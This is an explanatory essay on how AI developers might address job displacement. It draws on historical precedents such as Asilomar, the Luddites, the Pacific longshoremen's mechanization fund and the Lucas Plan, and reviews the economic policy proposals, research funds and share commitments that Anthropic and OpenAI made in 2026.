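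Critics of Asilomar object mainly to what the participants left out. The organisers deliberately concentrated on laboratory safety and set aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans. This made agreement possible in under four days, but it also meant that biologists decided which consequences counted. Senator Edward Kennedy praised them for thinking about the effects of their work, then complained that they were making public policy in private. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its own hearings and temporarily halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A panel of ordinary residents eventually recommended letting the work continue with extra safeguards.

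Economic effects were missing as well. In the 1980s companies used altered bacteria to make a hormone that increases cows' milk production. Many small dairy farmers opposed it because they expected more milk to lower prices and drive them out of business. American drug regulators approved the hormone in 1993 after judging whether it was safe and effective. Their review was not designed to protect farmers' livelihoods. A safety review of an AI model could likewise leave out its effect on call-centre agents' jobs.

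### How closely AI automation resembles these cases

| | Atomic scientists | Wiener | Asilomar geneticists | AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose cooperation they needed | Congress for civilian control, rival governments for arms control | Unions and manufacturers | Research laboratories and their funders | Rival developers, deployers and governments |
| Government's hold on the technology | It owned the bomb and paid for the laboratories | Weak in civilian industry | It paid for much of the research | It can tax and regulate, but private investors pay for most development |
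| The feared harm | Sudden mass death | Unemployment | Infection | Lost jobs, lower pay and fewer openings |
| What the scientists stood to gain | Freedom to do research | Nothing from the work he refused | Research results and, for some, patents and shares | Revenue and more valuable shares |

Asilomar is the only one of these cases in which scientists slowed their own work together, but the number of participants makes it difficult to use as a model for pacing the rollout of AI. If each developer independently has a 95% chance of keeping to a voluntary pause, the chance that all of them comply is about 77% with five developers and about 8% with 50. In reality, developers watch one another, so one defection could quickly lead to more. The geneticists also needed grants, and a researcher who ignored the letter risked losing them. An AI developer with private investors has no equivalent reason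 to comply unless a legislature creates one.

The type of harm matters too. A secure laboratory can contain a dangerous microbe while scientists study it. A developer can test privately whether a model answers calls correctly, but the effect on jobs appears only after employers start using the model. Employers and customers also have a reason to oppose delay because they gain from automation, while nobody benefits from an escaped microbe.

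The atomic scientists could show the public photographs of Hiroshima. Job losses are usually much less visible, especially when firms stop hiring beginners, and the people affected may never know that AI was the cause. Campaigners therefore depend more on statistics. The atomic scientists, Wiener and the Asilomar geneticists did not have to collect such data, so developers can learn little from them about measuring displacement.

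The campaign for civilian control is a better precedent for proposing policy. One legislature could establish civilian control, just as one could enact wage insurance or a trigger for longer unemployment benefits without agreement from rival developers or foreign governments. Wiener might have achieved more with Reuther if he had brought a proposal of that kind. But Congress could establish civilian control without raising taxes to support displaced workers, so a developer asking for new benefits should expect more resistance than the atomic scientists faced.

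Developers also differ from most of these scientists in how much they profit. Wiener had turned down the work, so he had no gains to share with car workers. Some of the geneticists did have commercial interests. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen signed the 1974 letter, and their universities applied for a patent on their technique that November, three months before Asilomar. The patents eventually earned the universities about $255 million. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. These interests gave outsiders a reason to want independent judges, though they don't show that either man's concern about safety was insincere.

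An AI company that warns about its own product can be suspected of trying to sell it, whereas nobody could suspect Wiener of trying to sell control machinery to Reuther. But a labour ministry can ask an AI company to help pay for the response to automation, which would have made little sense with a mathematics professor like Wiener.

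## How machine makers, unions and engineers handled earlier automation

Workers who lost jobs to machines have usually taken their demands to employers and legislators. The people who built the machines seldom paid for the consequences, although some warned about job losses or worked with unions.

### What the Luddites asked for

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816 and named themselves after an invented leader, Ned Ludd. In Nottinghamshire they were framework knitters, who made stockings. In Yorkshire most were croppers, skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy hand shears. In Lancashire many were cotton weavers.

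The croppers and weavers had first turned to Parliament for help. A Tudor statute banned gig mills, machines that did part of the cloth finishing, and the croppers petitioned Parliament to enforce it. Parliament suspended the ban in 1803 and repealed it in 1809. The weavers asked for a minimum wage, which the House of Commons refused in 1808.

The croppers also offered compromises. According to the historian E. P. Thompson in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), one proposal was that mill owners introduce the machines gradually and find other work for the displaced men. Another was a tax of sixpence a yard on cloth finished by machine, to support croppers looking for work.

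The framework knitters, by contrast, objected to employers who used wide frames to make shoddy stockings, hired men who had not served an apprenticeship and cut rates of pay. They did not object to the knitting frame itself, which had been invented more than two centuries earlier. When they attacked frames, they often spared those of employers who paid the customary rate. While the attacks continued, a committee led by the knitter Gravener Henson promoted a bill to regulate the trade. The Commons passed a weakened version in 1812, but the House of Lords rejected it.

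Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death that year, and the government sent thousands of soldiers to the textile districts. In January 1813 the authorities in York hanged 17 men. Some Nottinghamshire employers raised their rates for a while, but the croppers made no lasting gains. In Yorkshire, according to figures Thompson cites, the number of machine-driven shears rose from 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817. Of 3,378 croppers, 1,170 were then out of work and 1,445 had only part-time work.

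Economists call the belief that machines permanently reduce the number of jobs the "Luddite fallacy", because British employment kept growing for generations. Other writers think the Luddites have been misunderstood. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot", and the journalist Brian Merchant argues in *Blood in the Machine* (2023) that the Luddites were fighting over who would gain from the machines.

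Both lessons can be right, because one is about the whole economy over a century and the other is about particular workers within their lifetimes. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. A cropper who was 30 in 1811 would have been nearly 60 by 1840. The sixpenny tax also counts against the popular view that the Luddites were enemies of technology, since it would have raised no money unless the machines kept running.

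The croppers knew that the Marsden blacksmiths Enoch and James Taylor built shearing frames, and the Luddites nicknamed the sledgehammers they used to break the frames "Enoch". But the croppers addressed their proposals to mill owners and Parliament. They asked for a share of the savings from the firms that used the machines.

### The hearings of 1955

Congress held its first hearings on automation in October 1955, when a subcommittee heard nine days of evidence from manufacturers, union leaders and scientists. No witness opposed automation, but the subcommittee wrote in the Joint Committee on the Economic Report's *Automation and Technological Change* (1955) that the industry behind "thinking machines" ought not to be allowed to shift the problems they caused onto government and labour. It had found that some people developing labour-saving machines seemed unaware of what their work meant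 for the economy.

The subcommittee asked less of the machines' makers in its recommendations than that passage suggests. It wanted management to count the costs of displacement and retraining against the savings from automation, so the firm that installs the machine would pay them. In the earlier example, the call-centre firm keeps $12 million a year after paying for its software and cutting its prices. If it also paid the $10 million needed to support its former agents, it would still gain $2 million in the first year and $12 million in each later year.

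The subcommittee also suggested that firms consider the state of the economy in deciding when to install new machines, an early and voluntary version of pacing. It recommended no major economic legislation. The Employment Act of 1946, which committed the federal government to promoting high employment, seemed sufficient while jobs were plentiful.

Union leaders were also fairly relaxed at first. Parker (2022), in *Adapt or Resist?*, used the archives of the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions, to explain why. Industrial unions represented everyone in a plant, so their members included both workers who stood to gain from automation and workers who would lose their jobs. Their leaders asked for retraining, severance pay and early retirement instead of trying to stop the machines. Over time they shifted their emphasis from bargaining with individual firms to national legislation,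 which would relieve those firms of most of the cost.

Union leaders grew more worried about automation. In 1956 George Meany, the AFL-CIO's president, said that labour welcomed the new technology. In 1963 he told the federation's convention that automation was "rapidly becoming a curse to our society". TIME's *Smash the Machines* found the speech strange when 70 million Americans had jobs.

### John Snyder's warning

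John Snyder, the machine maker whose count of lost jobs was much too high, testified at the 1955 hearings. His company's TransfeRobot 200 could pick up parts, turn them over and weld, rivet or glue them. He later became one of the best-known Americans warning about automation.

In October 1963 the car workers' union reported in its newspaper what Snyder had recently told a Senate committee (UAW, 1963). He attacked several comforting beliefs, including the idea that building and maintaining automatic machines would create enough jobs for the people they replaced. If that were so, he said, nobody would save money by buying the machines. He also doubted that most displaced workers could retrain for better jobs or move to another region, because they tended to be older, less skilled and poorer.

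Snyder then said that neither his company nor other makers of automatic machinery had the resources "to bear the full burden" of helping everyone their machines affected. He said the responsibility was too large for any company or group of companies, so government had to take the lead, and Congress, business and the unions would have to work together. He also spoke of "a moral obligation to make a substantial contribution."

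This position demanded more of machine makers than treating job losses as the customer's problem. Snyder said, correctly, that machine makers could not pay for everything, but he accepted that they should do something. He and Al Hayes, president of the International Association of Machinists, founded and jointly chaired the American Foundation on Automation and Employment. Norbert Wiener had hoped for this kind of joint planning between manufacturers and unions when he wrote to Walter Reuther in 1949. But a foundation could not extend unemployment benefits or create public jobs, so Snyder went to the Senate because he needed the government to do those things.

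### The National Commission on automation

Senators introduced several bills to set up a national inquiry. One, reprinted in the Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964), called retraining, relocation and similar help "a responsibility of industry, and where necessary also of Government." In August 1964 President Johnson signed a law creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress. Its 14 members included Snyder, Hayes and Reuther, along with the economist Robert Solow and Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera.

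After Snyder died in April 1965, Thomas Watson Jr. replaced him. Watson was the head of IBM, which sold most of the world's computers. He joined the discussions but dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers, because his company made and sold them. He had a real conflict of interest, since two of the commission's main proposals might bring IBM new orders. One was a national computerised system for matching workers with jobs, and the other was bolder use of computers in health care.

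*Technology and the American Economy*, published in February 1966 by the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, concluded that weak demand, not technology, had caused the high unemployment of the previous decade. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by 2% a year between 1909 and 1947 and by 3.2% a year since then, while the labour force was also growing. If output per hour rises by 3.2% a year and the labour force by 1.9%, and working hours don't change, the economy must grow by about 5% a year to keep unemployment from rising, and it had grown more slowly than that.

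Technology helped determine which people lost their jobs, but demand determined how many were out of work and for how long. The commission cited as evidence the fall in unemployment from 5.4% to about 4% after tax cuts and other measures that began in early 1964, while firms were still automating.

The finding held up well for the rest of the 1960s, but it is less certain to apply to AI. The commission looked only ten years ahead and expected higher demand to lead employers to hire people. But a call centre that gets twice as many calls won't hire anyone if its software can answer them all.

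### What happened to the commission's proposals

To supplement economic growth, the commission proposed that government act as an employer of last resort for people who could not find work and guarantee every family a minimum income. It also wanted up to 14 years of free schooling, a permanent program to help families leave declining areas, and a federal takeover of state-run employment offices. It suggested a tax credit for firms that helped displaced workers. It still thought employers and their workers should handle most of the adjustment between themselves.

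In his introduction, the commission's chairman, Howard Bowen, rejected slowing technology down. The members disagreed about planning. Reuther, Hayes and another union leader wanted national economic planning without compulsion, and two other members supported them. Philip Sporn, an electricity executive, opposed even a permanent body of citizens to study national goals, because he thought it would hand a public debate to "a select elite".

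Most of the ambitious proposals failed. In 1970 the House of Representatives passed President Nixon's Family Assistance Plan, which would have guaranteed a modest minimum income to families with children, but the Senate never passed it. Congress funded public jobs during the 1970s, about 750,000 at the peak in 1978, but it never promised a job to everyone who wanted one, and it ended the programme in the early 1980s. States still run the employment offices, though many adopted computerised job listings.

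The timing hurt the commission's proposals. Congress had created the commission when people feared mass unemployment. By the time it reported 18 months later, spending on the Vietnam War was pushing unemployment down and officials were worrying about inflation. The proposals could have included a trigger that deferred their spending until unemployment rose again.

### A price for the work rules on the docks

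The International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union controlled much of how men loaded ships on the Pacific coast. Its contracts and customs limited the weight of each load, set the size of work gangs and sometimes required men to handle the same cargo several times. In October 1960 the union agreed with a group of employers to give up many of these rules in return for payments to workers. Employers could use labour-saving machines and did not have to hire unnecessary men, but they could not impose an exhausting workload on individuals.

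In return, the employers committed $29 million to a fund under the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960). They had already paid in $1.5 million, and they promised another $5 million a year for five and a half years. The annual payment came to around $500 for each of about 10,000 full-time men.

The fund guaranteed weekly pay if the new methods left men with too few hours. The guarantee did not cover hours lost to a fall in trade. The fund also provided benefits that included early retirement. A man who retired at 65 after 25 years' service could receive $7,920.

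The employers had limited their risk. If the fund could not meet all its obligations, the guarantees and benefits would shrink in proportion. An unauthorised stoppage could reduce the employers' contributions by up to $13,650 a day, which gave the union a reason to keep its members working.

The guarantee of 35 hours' pay a week cost little in its first few years because trade was booming, partly due to the Vietnam War. When the agreement ended in 1966, $13 million remained in the fund. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* describes how the union shared this out in bonuses of $1,200 to each full-time longshoreman and accepted a new contract without the guarantee. Giving it up seemed sensible at the time, but the men needed it soon afterwards.

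### Containers and the 1971 strike

Workers then began packing cargo into steel containers far from the sea, and a crane could lift each one on board in minutes. *Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969–July 1975*, a wage history from the Department of Labor, states that containers sharply reduced the work available. In July 1971 about 15,000 union members went on strike, closing the coast's ports for a total of 134 days, with a break under a court injunction.

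The February 1972 settlement restored a pay guarantee of at least 36 hours' pay a week for fully registered (Class A) men and 18 hours' pay for Class B men, who had lower priority for work. The employers limited their liability to $5.2 million a year, or $100,000 a week. At a wage of about $5 an hour, a Class A man with no work would need $180 a week, so the money would cover about 555 such men, fewer than 4% of the members who had gone on strike. It could top up the pay of men who were short of hours, but it could not have supported a large part of the workforce if employment had collapsed.

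The union and its employers could share their own savings, but they had trouble collecting money from anyone else. To help pay for the guarantee, the union won a tax of $1 a ton on containers that outside workers packed or unpacked near the ports. Freight companies that employed members of another union complained, and in May 1972 a federal judge ruled the tax illegal.

The 1973 contract promised that the registered workforce would shrink only as men retired or left, unless both sides agreed otherwise. This protected existing members well, but not people who might have joined later. The 1960 agreement had already left out Class B and casual workers by limiting its benefits to men who were fully registered at the time. Young people in dock towns lost their chance of a well-paid job and had no claim on the fund. Their position was much like that of the young Americans whom firms stopped hiring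 for occupations exposed to AI after 2022.

### Bargains in other trades

Several other unions obtained payments for displaced workers. In 1959 the meat-packing company Armour, which had just closed six plants and dismissed about 5,000 people, agreed with two unions to create a $500,000 "Automation Fund" and a committee that included neutral members. Killingsworth (1962), in *Industrial Relations and Automation*, points out that automation had hardly reached meat-packing and that Armour had closed the plants because they were obsolete. The fund came to only $100 for each person already dismissed, and it was meant for studying displacement and trying out remedies. The committee concluded that collective bargaining could not fully solve the problem without public policy.

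Airline navigators did better. Most overseas flights needed a navigator until around 1960, but by then small computers and other electronic equipment could do the entire job. The navigators at one airline threatened to strike when their contract ended. Everyone could see that the jobs were going, so the only real issue was severance pay. The navigators did not strike, and Killingsworth describes the settlement as generous.

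New York's newspaper typographers resisted for much longer. The leader of their trade had ignored Wiener's warning. Parker contrasts them with the industrial unions because nearly every typographer did the same work and faced the same threat. Their costly campaign delayed automation for more than a decade. In 1974 they accepted computerised typesetting in exchange for lifetime job guarantees for the existing printers.

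According to Parker's theory, unions with one main occupation will oppose automation. The West Coast longshoremen's union was of this kind but accepted automation in 1960, which suggests that a good enough offer can overcome the opposition. In 2016, Rotterdam's dockworkers went on strike over automation plans, then accepted them in return for job guarantees until 2020. In 2018, the union of Las Vegas casino and hotel workers settled for retraining and advance notice of new technology.

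Such agreements became common enough in the United States for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1971) to catalogue them. One gave New York's longshoremen a guaranteed annual wage. The agreements mostly protected people who already had jobs and a union.

### Kristen Nygaard and the Norwegian metalworkers

Some engineers tried to help workers influence a technology before their employers installed it. Around 1970 Kristen Nygaard, a Norwegian computer scientist who had co-created Simula, the first object-oriented programming language, began working with the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union. Its members wanted to understand the computer systems managers were using to plan and control production.

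Nygaard's team at the Norwegian Computing Center first expected to study the systems and write reports for the union. The researchers soon decided that reports would leave the members as dependent on experts as before. They changed the project's aim so that a result counted only if the union or its local branches acted on it. Groups of workers at four companies studied the systems in their own plants, decided what they wanted and put demands to management. The researchers wrote teaching material and answered technical questions. A public research council paid for the project.

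The work led to "data agreements", which local unions first signed in the mid-1970s. In 1975 the national federations of unions and employers signed one for much of the economy. Employers had to tell workers' representatives about planned computer systems early and in plain language. Workers could elect a "data steward" to follow the plans and receive training. A 1977 law on working conditions also gave workers the right to take part in designing these computer systems.

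None of this guaranteed anyone an income or a job, and managers kept the final decision. A union steward facing a large company's computing department also had limited time and knowledge. But the agreements dealt with a problem that money alone does not solve: workers usually hear about a new system after managers have bought it. Nygaard achieved more than Wiener had with Reuther partly because he had public funding, a research team and years to do the work. He also asked for something that employers could grant without giving up much.

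An AI developer could do similar work by explaining to call-centre workers' representatives what its software can and cannot do before their employer signs a contract. The developer would have to be willing to help people who might then argue against the purchase.

### The Lucas Plan

Engineers at Lucas Aerospace, a British maker of aircraft components that relied heavily on military orders, tried to change what the company produced. It had been cutting thousands of jobs as it merged factories, introduced new technology and faced lower defence spending. Shop stewards from its different unions and sites had formed a joint committee. In 1974 they met Tony Benn, the industry minister, who encouraged them to draw up their own plan.

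The committee wrote to about 180 outside experts and institutions for ideas and received only a handful of useful replies. It then asked the company's own workers what they could make with their skills and equipment. The plan it published in January 1976 contained about 150 products, including heat pumps, kidney machines, a hybrid petrol-electric engine and a vehicle that could run on both roads and railways. In an early attempt to steer automation, the designers also proposed remote-controlled machines that would use an operator's skill instead of replacing it.

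Lucas rejected the plan and said it would stay in its existing business. It refused to negotiate with the joint committee, which was not an official union body. The Labour government and the national unions did not force the company to reconsider. The campaign may have delayed some job cuts, but Lucas funded almost none of the proposals. In 1981 it dismissed Mike Cooley, one of the engineers who had led the work.

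Some of the ideas were good. Hybrid vehicles and heat pumps later became large industries, though that does not prove Lucas could have made money from them in 1976. The engineers had the technical knowledge to propose a different direction but no control over investment, so the plan depended on managers who did not want it. Engineers at an AI company who want to build tools that help agents rather than replace them face the same obstacle.

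### When somebody paid

In the cases where workers received substantial payments, they were able to delay the employer's savings from automation.

| Case | What workers could withhold | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Yorkshire croppers, before 1812 | Nothing lawfully, because unions were illegal | Nobody |
| West Coast longshoremen, 1960 | Work at every port, and changes to the contract | Shipping employers |
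| Airline navigators, about 1960 | Overseas flights | The airline |
| New York printers, 1974 | The printing of newspapers | Publishers |
| Norwegian metalworkers, 1970s | Cooperation with new systems | The state for research, employers for stewards' time |
| Lucas Aerospace, 1976 | Aircraft parts, but not investment decisions | Nobody |

This power tends to disappear once the machines are running. Killingsworth noticed that strikes had become much less effective in the telephone, gas and electricity industries because supervisors could keep the automatic equipment going. A union therefore has to bargain before automation is complete. This also makes early warnings from developers valuable, since they can reach workers while an employer still needs their cooperation.

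It also helped that employers could not easily undercut one another. The Pacific Maritime Association bargained for companies along the whole coast, so a firm that paid into the fund was not at a disadvantage against a rival in the next port. AI developers make the same point when they ask for rules that apply to every company. Prosperity also made agreement easier, since the longshore employers paid for a guarantee during a boom, when few men needed it.

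Most call-centre agents have none of these advantages. Few belong to a strong union, their employer can move calls to another country, and the software can keep answering calls during a strike. They would need legislation to get what the longshoremen negotiated in their contract.

The croppers' sixpenny tax shows one way to do that. Suppose the 1,000 agents had handled 10 million calls a year, at a wage cost of $4 a call. The software costs 80 cents a call. A levy of 20 cents a call would raise $2 million a year, so in five years it would cover the $10 million needed to support the agents. The firm would pay $1 a call, a quarter of what it used to. The government would have to advance the money, because the agents need it in the first few months. A legislature could also apply the levy to every call centre that serves customers in the country, including ones abroad, whereas the longshoremen's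 private tax on containers failed when it reached firms outside their agreement.

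## What AI companies have proposed and paid for

Only a legislature can impose a levy like that, but AI developers can warn people, publish data, propose laws and give money on their own. By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had done some of each. Most of their proposals would need Congress to enact them and taxpayers to fund them.

### Warnings and usage data

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended his warnings about lasting job loss in a June 2026 essay with the same title as the company's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that such job loss is undesirable and dangerous, and that he had spoken about it so that officials and companies could prepare. He also thinks there is a decent chance it will happen despite everyone's efforts. The essay's section on jobs names no occupations or dates, so a labour ministry could not use it to decide where to send help first.

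Developers have been more specific about how people use their products. Anthropic regularly publishes its Economic Index, which sorts conversations with Claude by occupation and task. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft published a similar study of 200,000 conversations with its Copilot assistant. OpenAI has studied how people hand work to Codex, its coding agent. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on AI economics, reports that 98% of OpenAI's own employees had used Codex in the previous month, compared with 17% of users at other organisations and 1% of individual users. Over six months, the share of individual users who had given it at least one task that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 2% to 26%. The newsletter criticises the study for mostly measuring output in tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, because more tokens do not necessarily mean more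 finished work.

A company can stop publishing such data at any time. Anthropic acknowledges that one company's data can't show everything, and wants the government to require AI companies, including Anthropic, to report on deployment and its effects on workers. It also wants a small government unit to track AI's spread through the economy sector by sector and identify early signs that a response is needed.

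### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* matches policies to the American unemployment rate, which was 4.3% when the company published it.

| Unemployment | Main measure | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 5%, with many people changing jobs | Investment accounts for all Americans | Wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for keeping staff, easier licensing |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically | Help for the worst-hit industries, monthly payments to people without benefits |
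| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support | Possibly basic income, public wealth funds and new taxes |

The investment accounts would build on those the federal government already provides for newborns. Anthropic would extend them first to young adults and workers in exposed occupations, and eventually to everyone of working age. People could withdraw money to retrain or move house. The existing accounts can hold only index funds, and Anthropic wants to allow shares in AI companies too.

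Such accounts grow slowly. At a 7% annual return, a $5,000 deposit would grow to about $6,600 after four years and $19,300 after twenty. A call-centre agent who loses her job in 2030 could pay for a short course but not a year's rent. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts would not cushion job losses in the near term, and argues that they must therefore start early.

Anthropic cites mixed evidence for its other measures. American research suggests that wage insurance can pay for itself, because people return to work sooner, claim fewer benefits and pay more tax. Studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. The Canadian trial offered displaced workers 75% of the gap between their old and new pay for up to two years, but had little effect on how quickly they found jobs. Tax credits for keeping workers can preserve jobs in a crisis, but they can also prop up unproductive firms and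 attract fraud. The evidence Anthropic cites on retraining is mixed, as were the studies that Dynan and colleagues reviewed. Online job-matching systems have had modest effects.

At around 10% unemployment, Anthropic's priority becomes longer unemployment benefits. It wants them extended automatically and in the same way in every state, and cites research from the Great Recession and the pandemic that found extended benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work.

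It also suggests monthly payments to people who have used up their benefits and to new entrants to the workforce who have searched for some time without finding a job. Including new entrants matters because unemployment insurance, like the longshoremen's fund, protects only people who already had jobs. Payments could be higher for those who move into fields with staff shortages, such as nursing or child care.

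Unemployment can stay well below the 10% threshold while pay falls sharply, as in one version of Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030. Windfall Trust suggests watching hiring and labour force participation instead of unemployment. Anthropic agrees that governments should also monitor participation, wages and labour's share of income, but it doesn't say what levels should prompt action.

Anthropic has proposed gradually moving everyone's benefits toward a common minimum if unemployment exceeds all previous peaks. If benefits replace half of former pay, someone who earned $40,000 receives $20,000 a year, and someone who earned $120,000 receives $60,000. That difference may be reasonable for six months while both look for work, but it is harder to justify after five years, when neither has much prospect of returning to their old job.

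Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for this scenario. It lists possible ways to raise money, including higher capital gains taxes, consumption taxes and levies on AI use, and to distribute it, such as a basic income or shares in AI companies. It also warns that some of its early measures could do harm at this stage by tying income more closely to employment when society needs to loosen that link.

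In his essay, Amodei says society should readily accept the inefficiency of measures that protect jobs, since AI's productivity gains would probably offset it. He suggests funding a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or capital gains. Neither he nor Anthropic proposes a tax rate. Windfall Trust concludes that the government would end up paying to deal with the harm automation causes, although Anthropic says it is willing to contribute its fair share.

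### OpenAI's policy ideas

OpenAI published a shorter and less detailed set of proposals in April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) describes a public wealth fund, a safety net that responds quickly, and faster construction of the electricity grid. The Next Web (2026) reports that AI companies would provide part of the fund's initial capital. According to Particle News, unemployment benefits and wage insurance would expand automatically when job losses from AI crossed set thresholds.

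OpenAI also wants to shift taxes from payrolls to corporate income and capital gains. The call-centre firm that replaced 1,000 agents shows why. Workers and employers together pay 15.3% of wages in payroll tax, so the government collected about $6.1 million a year on the agents' $40 million of wages. With the agents gone, the firm keeps $12 million and the developer makes $3 million. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, their combined profit of $15 million yields less than $3.2 million in tax. The rate would have to be about 41% to replace the lost payroll tax. The loss would be smaller if the agents soon found other jobs and started paying payroll tax again.

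Another proposal is for employers to test a 32-hour week at full pay. If AI takes over a fifth of a call centre's work, 100 agents could each work 32 hours instead of 40 and nobody would have to leave. But the employer would save nothing on wages and would still have to pay for the software, so it would probably agree only if a union, a subsidy or a law gave it a reason to. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI wants access to AI to be as basic to economic life as literacy or electricity. Wider access would help people use the technology and enlarge OpenAI's market.

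OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory." The company did not set tax rates or thresholds, or say how much of its own money or stock it would put into the wealth fund. It offered research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models, and planned discussions at a new space in Washington. By June 9 it had received more than 400 responses and was still choosing whom to fund.

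### Talks about public ownership

Huamani reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Senator Bernie Sanders in spring 2026 to discuss giving the public a stake in AI companies. Sanders introduced his own plan, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, in a newspaper article on June 1. Garekar describes the act as a one-time 50% tax on AI companies' stock. Sanders reasons that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so the wealth it creates should benefit everyone.

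Half of Anthropic's stock would have been worth roughly $700 billion at the price in its November 2026 share offering. A public fund that paid out 4% of that each year would distribute $28 billion, or a little over $100 for each American adult. Stakes in several companies would raise the figure, but paying every adult even $1,000 a year would require about $6.5 trillion of shares.

President Trump was interested in public ownership too. On June 10 he told reporters that he would soon meet the heads of leading AI companies to discuss "giving back" to the public, and predicted that the public would become very rich. Garekar reported that the meeting would cover government stakes in the companies.

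Neither set of talks visibly affected Anthropic's public offering five months later. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) lists seven buyers in a private share sale alongside the offering, all of them technology companies. The shares Anthropic set aside for public benefit went to one of its own subsidiaries, and Sanders's tax remained a proposal.

### The windfall clause

In 2020, well before these talks, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a "windfall clause", a contract in which an AI company promises to give away part of any extraordinarily large future profits. They thought companies would find this easier to accept early, when such profits seemed unlikely and nobody knew which company would make them.

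In one illustrative version, a company owes nothing on annual profits below 0.1% of world output. It owes 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. If world output is $110 trillion, the first threshold is $110 billion and the second is $1.1 trillion. A company with $500 billion in profit would then owe $3.9 billion, and one with $2 trillion would owe about $190 billion.

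The clause would therefore have provided nothing for workers displaced by a moderately profitable company. Unlike most later promises, it would have been legally binding, but leading developers did not adopt it at the time.

In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and assigned anything above that to its non-profit parent. It abandoned the caps when it restructured in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. The foundation pledged its first $25 billion to health and to protecting society against AI risks, rather than to displaced workers.

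### The basic income trial

Altman also helped pay for one of the largest American trials of a guaranteed income. He proposed it in 2016, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, and later gave $14 million of his own money toward the roughly $60 million cost. The non-profit OpenResearch ran the trial.

From late 2020, the researchers paid 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. A randomly assigned comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were 21 to 40 years old and had low or moderate household incomes.

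Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported the effects on work in July 2024. People who received $1,000 a month worked about 1.3 hours less each week than the other group and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. Their income, not counting the payments, fell by about $1,500 a year, which left them about $10,500 a year better off overall. They spent much of the extra time on leisure and did not get noticeably better jobs. They spent more on food, rent and transport, and gave more help to other people. Their stress fell and their mental health improved in the first year, but these gains then faded.

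The trial is good evidence that a modest payment does not make most people stop working, but much weaker evidence about a world in which AI has removed the jobs. Participants could still find work, and they knew the payments would end after three years, which gave them a reason to keep their jobs. A thousand people spread across two states are also too few to affect local wages or prices, but a payment to everyone might.

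### Anthropic's research fund and fellowships

In 2025 Anthropic offered research awards of $10,000 to $50,000 for studies that researchers could finish in six months. It found many small grants difficult to manage, and in June 2026 it replaced them with a $200 million Economic Futures Research Fund.

Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) says most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, enough for about 7 to 40 projects. Only institutions can apply. Anthropic wants large trials of ideas from its framework, such as new forms of unemployment insurance, guaranteed jobs and workplace AI systems that employees help to design. It also suggests a "fire drill", in which a state would rapidly expand selected training and job-placement programmes to learn whether they still work at that size. This would address a gap in the evidence, since a programme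 that places 200 people in local jobs may fail when 20,000 apply.

The agenda also includes long trials of an income that people could live on. Paying 1,000 people $2,000 a month for five years would cost $120 million, more than half of the fund, and a $30 million grant would cover only 250 people. A five-year trial would also finish after 2030, when lasting job losses might already have begun. Anthropic therefore asks researchers to share findings at important stages instead of waiting until the end.

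Anthropic also promised $150 million for a fellowship programme called Claude Corps. *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026) reports that the programme will place 1,000 people early in their careers with non-profit organisations for a year to help the organisations use AI. Fellows don't need a particular degree. At least 400 host organisations will each receive $10,000 and free credits for Claude.

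The programme costs about $150,000 per fellow, including pay and support. It gives paid work to people starting their careers, for whom there are already signs of weaker hiring. But a thousand one-year posts are very few in a national labour market, and the fellows will also spread the use of Anthropic's product.

### The 5% share fund

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a much larger commitment, a fund that would hold 5% of the company's shares. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the fund might make large donations to non-profits or payments to particular groups of people. Anthropic gives the effects of AI on the labour market as an example of a problem that may need "bolder approaches" than its existing $200 million.

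According to 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026), a Japanese report on the final share prospectus, Anthropic had transferred about 847 million shares to the fund, worth around $70.3 billion at the offer price of $83. The board can add up to 2% more of the company each time the share price passes a milestone. The first milestone is $124.50, which is 50% above the offer price, and the next is about $187, which is 50% above the first. To pass a milestone, the price must have closed above it on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days.

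This resembles the windfall clause, since the public's share rises with the company's success. It would start paying much sooner, because it depends on the share price rather than on annual profits above $100 billion. But the board decides each time whether to add the extra shares, while a windfall clause would oblige any company that signed it to pay.

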